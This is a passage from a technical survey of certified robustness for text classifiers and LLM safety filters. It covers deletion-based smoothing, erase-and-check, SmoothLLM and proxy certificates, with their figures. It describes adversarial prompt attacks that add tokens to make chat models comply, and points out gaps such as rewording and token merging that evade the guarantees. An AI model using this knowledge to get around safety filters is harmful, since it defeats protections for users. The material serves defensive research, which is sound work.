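| Data | Average words | Masked or deleted | Ordinary accuracy | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
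|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. It was largest for film reviews, where a single "not" can decide the verdict and most copies will not contain it. Evidence of a text's topic, or that it is spam, is spread throughout the text. On AG News, deleting 95% of the words leaves about two per article, and the vote was still 87.8% accurate. The certificate also suits such tasks better, since a few arbitrary edits can reverse the true verdict of a review but rarely change a news article's topic.

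The radii in the table look similar, but RanMASK's cover only substitutions, whereas CERT-ED's also cover insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues therefore count how many texts each certificate covers. On SatNews, they report that CERT-ED covers up to 10^10 times as many texts at the same certified accuracy. A factor of 10^10 corresponds to only between one and two extra edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,265 words and hundreds of positions, allowing one more edit multiplies the count by more than a million.

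Deletion also makes the copies shorter, so they take less time to classify. Certifying one film review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, whose copies keep their full length. On AG News, where texts are short, masking worked better at high rates. With 90% of the words masked or deleted, RanMASK had a median radius of four, compared with three for CERT-ED, and was slightly more accurate. Masks show how far apart the remaining words were, which probably helps more when only a few are left.

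Certified accuracy shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as edits increase, which median radii do not. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of a CERT-ED model on AG News as 84.7% for one edit, 75.2% for two, 60.3% for three, 38.2% for four and 14.5% for five. For insertions, they also tried a substitute that needs less computation. It runs the network on a single random copy of the text and accepts the prediction if the network's confidence reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of unlabelled texts so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are accepted after an attack has changed their prediction. The substitute's certified accuracy was 66.3% for one insertion and 23.5% for three. It still needs a small vote to choose the class, and its guarantee holds on average rather than for any particular text.

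Under actual attacks on AG News, with a rate of 90%, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK against word substitutions. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 54.4%, compared with 45.1% for RanMASK and 29.0% for the ordinary network. But under Clare, an attack that also inserts words, RanMASK kept 77.3% and CERT-ED 67.9%, even though RanMASK has no guarantee against insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, because CERT-ED answers faster and Clare could therefore query it about twice as often. Attacks that run out of time count as failures in these tests, so all the figures probably overstate robustness.

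### Deletion rates that depend on length

A rate of 90% leaves two words of a 20-word review but 100 words of a 1,000-word one. The short review may become unreadable, while the long one could tolerate more noise and so receive a larger radius. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the deletion rate grow with the length n of the text:

p(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n).

The experiments on film reviews used p_min = 0.9 and k = 23. A review of 460 words then has a rate of 95% and one of 230 words has a rate of 90%, so both keep 23 words on average. Shorter reviews also have a rate of 90%, because a lower rate would leave them with almost no certified radius.

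The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The clean and altered texts can still produce the same copy, but the ratio of the copy's probabilities under the two texts now depends on how many words it contains. The certificate groups the copies by their number of words and uses the same greedy calculation used for random edge flipping. The result depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence, so the defender checks combinations of insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of individual texts. This takes less than 5% of the running time.

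A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length. For each group, it searches for the number of remaining words that gives the largest radius while keeping certified accuracy above a chosen level, such as 75%. The table gives accuracy and the mean certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified texts. The Yelp task is to predict a review's rating on a five-point scale.

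| Data | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

On Yelp, all three methods fell more than ten percentage points below the ordinary accuracy of 69.3%. Telling a three-star review from a four-star one depends on details that deletion removes.

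Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of certified texts grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but most of this growth comes from deleting more words, which a fixed deletion rate can also do. On SpamAssassin, the median number of certified texts was about 10^39 for CERT-ED at a rate of 90% and 10^73 for AdaptDel+. Raising CERT-ED's rate to 95% gives 10^67, with accuracy still at 97.8%. The remaining gap to AdaptDel+ is about one edit. On LUN, AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% had practically the same accuracy as CERT-ED at that rate and gained less than one edit at the median. Adapting the rate mainly benefits texts much longer than average.

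AdaptDel's larger certificates did not clearly improve accuracy under attack. On 200 film reviews, its accuracy was 57.5% under BERT-Attack and 48.5% under TextFooler, another substitution attack, while CERT-ED's was 58.0% and 53.0%. Both did far better than an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy fell from 94% to 6% under BERT-Attack, but that network was the best of the three under a different attack, Clare.

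### Limiting the effect of each edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies a convolutional text classifier without voting, by limiting how much one edit can change its scores. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, here counts single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. If no edit can change the margin by more than G, a prediction with margin m withstands at least m/G edits, rounded down. Finding m takes one run of the network and no random samples, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

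A limit of this kind, called a Lipschitz constant, requires a measure of distance at every layer. Edit distance applies to characters but not to the sequences of vectors inside the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use a version for vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. They then bound how much each part of the network can increase this measure.

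- In the embedding table, one edit costs at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer multiplies each vector by several weight matrices, one for each position in its window. It enlarges the distance by at most the sum of the matrices' norms, which measure how much each can stretch a vector.
- A ReLU never enlarges the distance.
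- The last step adds up the vectors at all positions and computes the class scores. The sum does not depend on where a vector stands, so shifting the later characters does no harm. The margin changes by at most the distance times the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

Multiplying these factors gives G. Suppose the factor for the embedding table is 1, the matrices of a single convolutional layer have norms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1, and the last factor is 0.8. Then G = 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and a prediction with a margin of 1.9 withstands two edits. Multiplying the factors treats an edit as having its worst possible effect in every layer at once, so G can be a very loose bound for an ordinary network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore keep G at 1 during training, which forces the network to produce large margins without large weights.

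On AG News, the method certified 38.8% accuracy for one edit and 13.9% for two. In tests on four datasets, verification was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with existing methods. For comparison, CERT-ED runs a much larger network 5,000 times per text.

Even so, voting gives much stronger guarantees on AG News. One character edit amounts to at most two word edits, even if it adds a space that splits a word in two, so a certificate for two word edits covers any single character edit, and one for four covers any two. If the edits in Zargarbashi and colleagues' test were to whole words, as in *CERT-ED*, the certified accuracy was at least 75.2% for one character edit and 38.2% for two. Part of this advantage comes from RoBERTa's pretraining, which the convolutional network lacks. The Lipschitz bound does not yet apply to such models, because it covers only convolutional classifiers.

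## Prompts to large language models

For large language models, researchers certify decisions with few possible outcomes, such as whether a safety filter flags a prompt, whether a response is judged harmful, or which label the model gives when used as a classifier. Proving that a free-text answer never changes would be infeasible and of little use, because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. Layer-by-layer proofs cannot handle models of this size, so all these certificates use only the model's outputs.

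### Erase-and-check

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but extra text in the prompt can make a model comply. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) put a safety filter in front of the model and certify the filter's classification. They assume the attacker adds at most d tokens (words or fragments of words) to a harmful prompt.

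The erase-and-check procedure runs a safety filter on the incoming prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker appends 15 tokens to a harmful request, and the maximum number of tokens to erase is set to 20. The defender removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20. Removing 15 leaves exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request, the procedure flags the altered prompt too, whatever the 15 tokens were.

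When a filter can give different answers to the same prompt, the probability of flagging the altered prompt is at least the probability that the filter flags the original. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, which can be measured without running an attack.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a chat model instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", detected 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test prompts. With so few prompts, a perfect score is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 97.5%.

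One flagged version is enough to reject a prompt because the guarantee only needs to cover harmful prompts that the filter might miss. Few people would alter a harmless prompt to get it refused. The smoothed malware detector let a minority of votes flag a file for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the shortened versions could certify at most d/2 added tokens, and always fewer than the number of versions that the filter flags. With d = 20, the limit is ten tokens, compared with 20 for erase-and-check.

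### The number of checks

The number of versions the defender must check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number, including the full prompt, when the defender receives a prompt of n tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check | n = 40, d = 3 | n = 40, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 118 | 611 |
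| Scattered | 1 + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 10,701 | 619 billion |

With DistilBERT as the filter, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt on average. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for up to two, 4.6 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six. The harmless prompts in these tests averaged only about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt has about 6,500 versions with up to six tokens removed, and a 40-token prompt has 4.6 million.

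For attacks that add an ending to the prompt, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in their tests. However, the random 30% includes the original request only 30% of the time, so the provable detection rate is at most 30%.

### False alarms and gaps

The certified detection rate is the same for every d, but a larger d gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" can leave "How do I kill", which the filter may flag as harmful. To limit such errors, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts as well as complete ones.

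For endings of up to 20 tokens, the procedure wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. With DistilBERT, the rate was 1.7% (two of 120 prompts) for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 0.8% (one of 120) for up to six scattered tokens. Llama 2 made more errors as the number of versions grew, so its block tests only went up to 12 tokens.

False alarms would probably be more common in practice. The harmless prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, cover subjects such as solar energy and Halloween and are easy to tell from harmful requests. Most have fewer than 20 tokens, so raising d from 20 to 30 adds hardly any checks. Longer prompts, and prompts about medicine or computer security, would be a much harder test of the filter.

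The guarantee covers only additions. If the attacker rewords the request, no shortened version equals the original, and detection depends on whether the filter classifies the new wording as harmful. For Llama 2, the filter misses 8% of harmful prompts in their original form, and these have no protection. The proof also assumes that the original tokens stay intact. If added characters merge with the last word into a new token, removing whole tokens may not restore the original request.

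### A vote on the filter's verdict

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to replaced tokens, and so to a small amount of rewording. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) randomly replace tokens in many copies of a prompt and average the filter's outputs. As with random edge flipping, they base the guarantee on the least favourable filter that fits the observed average.

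The usual greedy calculation allows the worst-case filter to flag a fraction of a copy. A filter that always gives the same result on the same text must flag each copy entirely or not at all, so Chen and colleagues add this constraint. This turns the calculation into a 0–1 knapsack problem, which involves choosing whole items within a weight limit, and can tighten the bound.

On AdvBench, a filter based on GPT-4o was certified against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. A filter based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a fixed region added for the attack. A guarantee against two replaced tokens covers few of the ways a person could rephrase a request.

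### What SmoothLLM assumes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes a majority vote over the model's responses to N copies of the prompt, each with a small percentage of its characters changed at random. A judge decides which responses are harmful, and the defence returns a response that agrees with the majority.

The guarantee concerns attacks that append a string to a harmful request. It assumes that the string is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters have changed. The probability a that a random copy changes at least k of them follows from simple counting. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack, which has the probability

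Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

For a = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. Robey and colleagues typically use no more than 20 copies.

SmoothLLM's guarantee needs so few copies of the prompt because it relies heavily on an assumption about how random changes disrupt attacks. It covers only attacks that fit this assumption, rather than a whole perturbation set, and a defender cannot check whether an attack that nobody has seen yet will fit.

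Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, and did not drop to zero. The researchers therefore adopted a weaker assumption, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. Then a is at least (1 − ε) times the probability that a copy has at least k changed characters in the string.

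In the example for Llama 2, the attack's measured success rate falls below 5% when six of its characters are changed, so k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and each copy has 24 changed characters. The probability that at least six of these fall in the added part is 97.8%, so a is at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives a success rate above 99.99% for the defence.

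That figure is too optimistic, because the formula needs a limit for each attack, and the 5% is an average over many. Suppose that 5% of the attacks survive every random change and the rest survive none. The average is still 5%, but the surviving attacks succeed however many copies vote, so the defence stops only 95% of attacks. This is consistent with the data. When each copy changed a consecutive run of characters, the fitted success rate on Llama 2 levelled off at 4.3%.

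### Certifying a language model's labels

A language model can also work as an ordinary classifier, for instance by answering "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, adapt the masking certificate to this use and test it on GPT-3.5. Their method has four steps:

- A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and only a fixed number of the most important ones remain.
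- The method makes 1,000 copies. Each keeps a random selection of the remaining words and replaces the others with similar words, mainly from the dictionary WordNet.
- It groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
- GPT-3.5 classifies the remaining copies, and the most frequent label wins.

The masking certificate requires a lead of more than 2Δ, where Δ is the chance that a copy shows a changed word. Wang and colleagues require only 2γΔ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is meant to reflect that a copy with a changed word often keeps its label.

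The table shows the average certified radius, measured in words. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words. GSM8K is a collection of math word problems, and the final number is used as the label.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
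| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Taking synonyms from a dictionary also made the method about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise.

These radii are estimates because the method replaces words with synonyms, which the proof does not cover. The proof holds only if the original and attacked texts give identical copies whenever all the changed words are replaced. Masking guarantees this, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the dictionary may offer different synonyms for the two words.

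Wang and colleagues also do not compute γ but use the winning label's share of the votes. This assumes that a copy's vote is independent of whether the copy shows the attacked word. An attacker would choose a word for which this is false. Suppose that 40% of the copies show a crucial word and all vote "positive", as do 80% of the others. "Positive" then has 88% of the votes and a lead of 76 percentage points. The estimate requires a lead of 2 × 0.88 × 0.4, or about 70 points, so it certifies the prediction against one replacement. But if replacing the crucial word flips every vote in the first group, "positive" keeps only 48% and loses.

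The radius also applies to the shortened text, but changing one word of the full text may alter which words the first step keeps. Discarding copies creates another gap in the guarantee, as it did for the filtered votes on graphs, because an attack can change which group is the largest.

The problem is clearest on GSM8K. The theorem covers every word replacement, including one that turns "three apples" into "four apples" and so changes the correct answer. A model that solves both versions has a true radius of zero on such a problem. An average radius of 1.16 therefore makes sense only if the attacker is limited to synonyms, and the theorem does not impose that limit.

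### Replacing most of the vote with one call

The cost of voting matters more for large models than for earlier, smaller classifiers. If one call costs a cent, a vote over 2,000 copies costs 20 dollars per prompt. The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues move most of this cost to a single calibration before deployment.

The proxy is the confidence test on a single random copy that they tried with CERT-ED, with false approvals limited to 5% on average. To set its threshold, the defender runs the full certificate on a few hundred typical texts. A false approval is one where the proxy approves a text that the full certificate rejects, so the defender picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy, given one random copy of each rejected text, approves few enough of them. For a new input, the defender uses 50 copies to determine the label and one more to decide on approval, so the process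 takes 51 calls instead of 2,000.

The calibration must allow for the attack. Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9 and the attacker deletes r words. As in the deletion certificate, the attack can then multiply the approval rate by at most 1/0.9ʳ. To keep the rate below 5% after one deletion, it must be at most 4.5% on clean texts. With 500 calibration texts, the proxy may then approve at most 21 that the full certificate rejects.

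The results on AG News, for a RoBERTa classifier with random deletion, are as follows.

| Changed words | Certified by the full vote | Approved by the proxy | Approved by the proxy but not certified by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

Zargarbashi and colleagues use the correction for deleted words, although they present these results as a guarantee against inserted words. An inserted word survives in 10% of the copies, and calibration on clean texts gives no information about those copies. Accounting for them raises the limit on false approvals from 5% to about 5.1% for one insertion and 13% for three.

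A defender can also run the proxy first and the full vote only when the proxy rejects a text. At the approval rates in the table, this takes about 620 calls per text for one changed word and 1,540 for three. This combination certifies more texts than the proxy alone, but it keeps the proxy's false approvals.

### What an average guarantee allows

The proxy's 5% limit on errors applies to all inputs, including those it rejects, so errors can make up a much larger share of the approvals. For five changed words, the proxy approved 4.5% of the texts, and the full vote had not certified almost three quarters of these. Some of them may still be robust, because the full certificate is incomplete, but the proxy provides no evidence of this.

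Errors can also concentrate in particular classes. On CIFAR-10, with small changes to the images, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer lacked a full certificate, compared with about 4% for ships. Separate thresholds for each class would help, but they need more calibration data.

The guarantee also requires the clean text to come from the same source as the calibration texts, although an attacker may then alter it in the worst possible way. This requirement is reasonable for news articles that someone tampers with later, but doubtful for a safety filter, because a person who wants a harmful response writes the whole prompt. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a proxy could wrongly approve every one of them and still stay within a 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend proxies for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full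 certificate.
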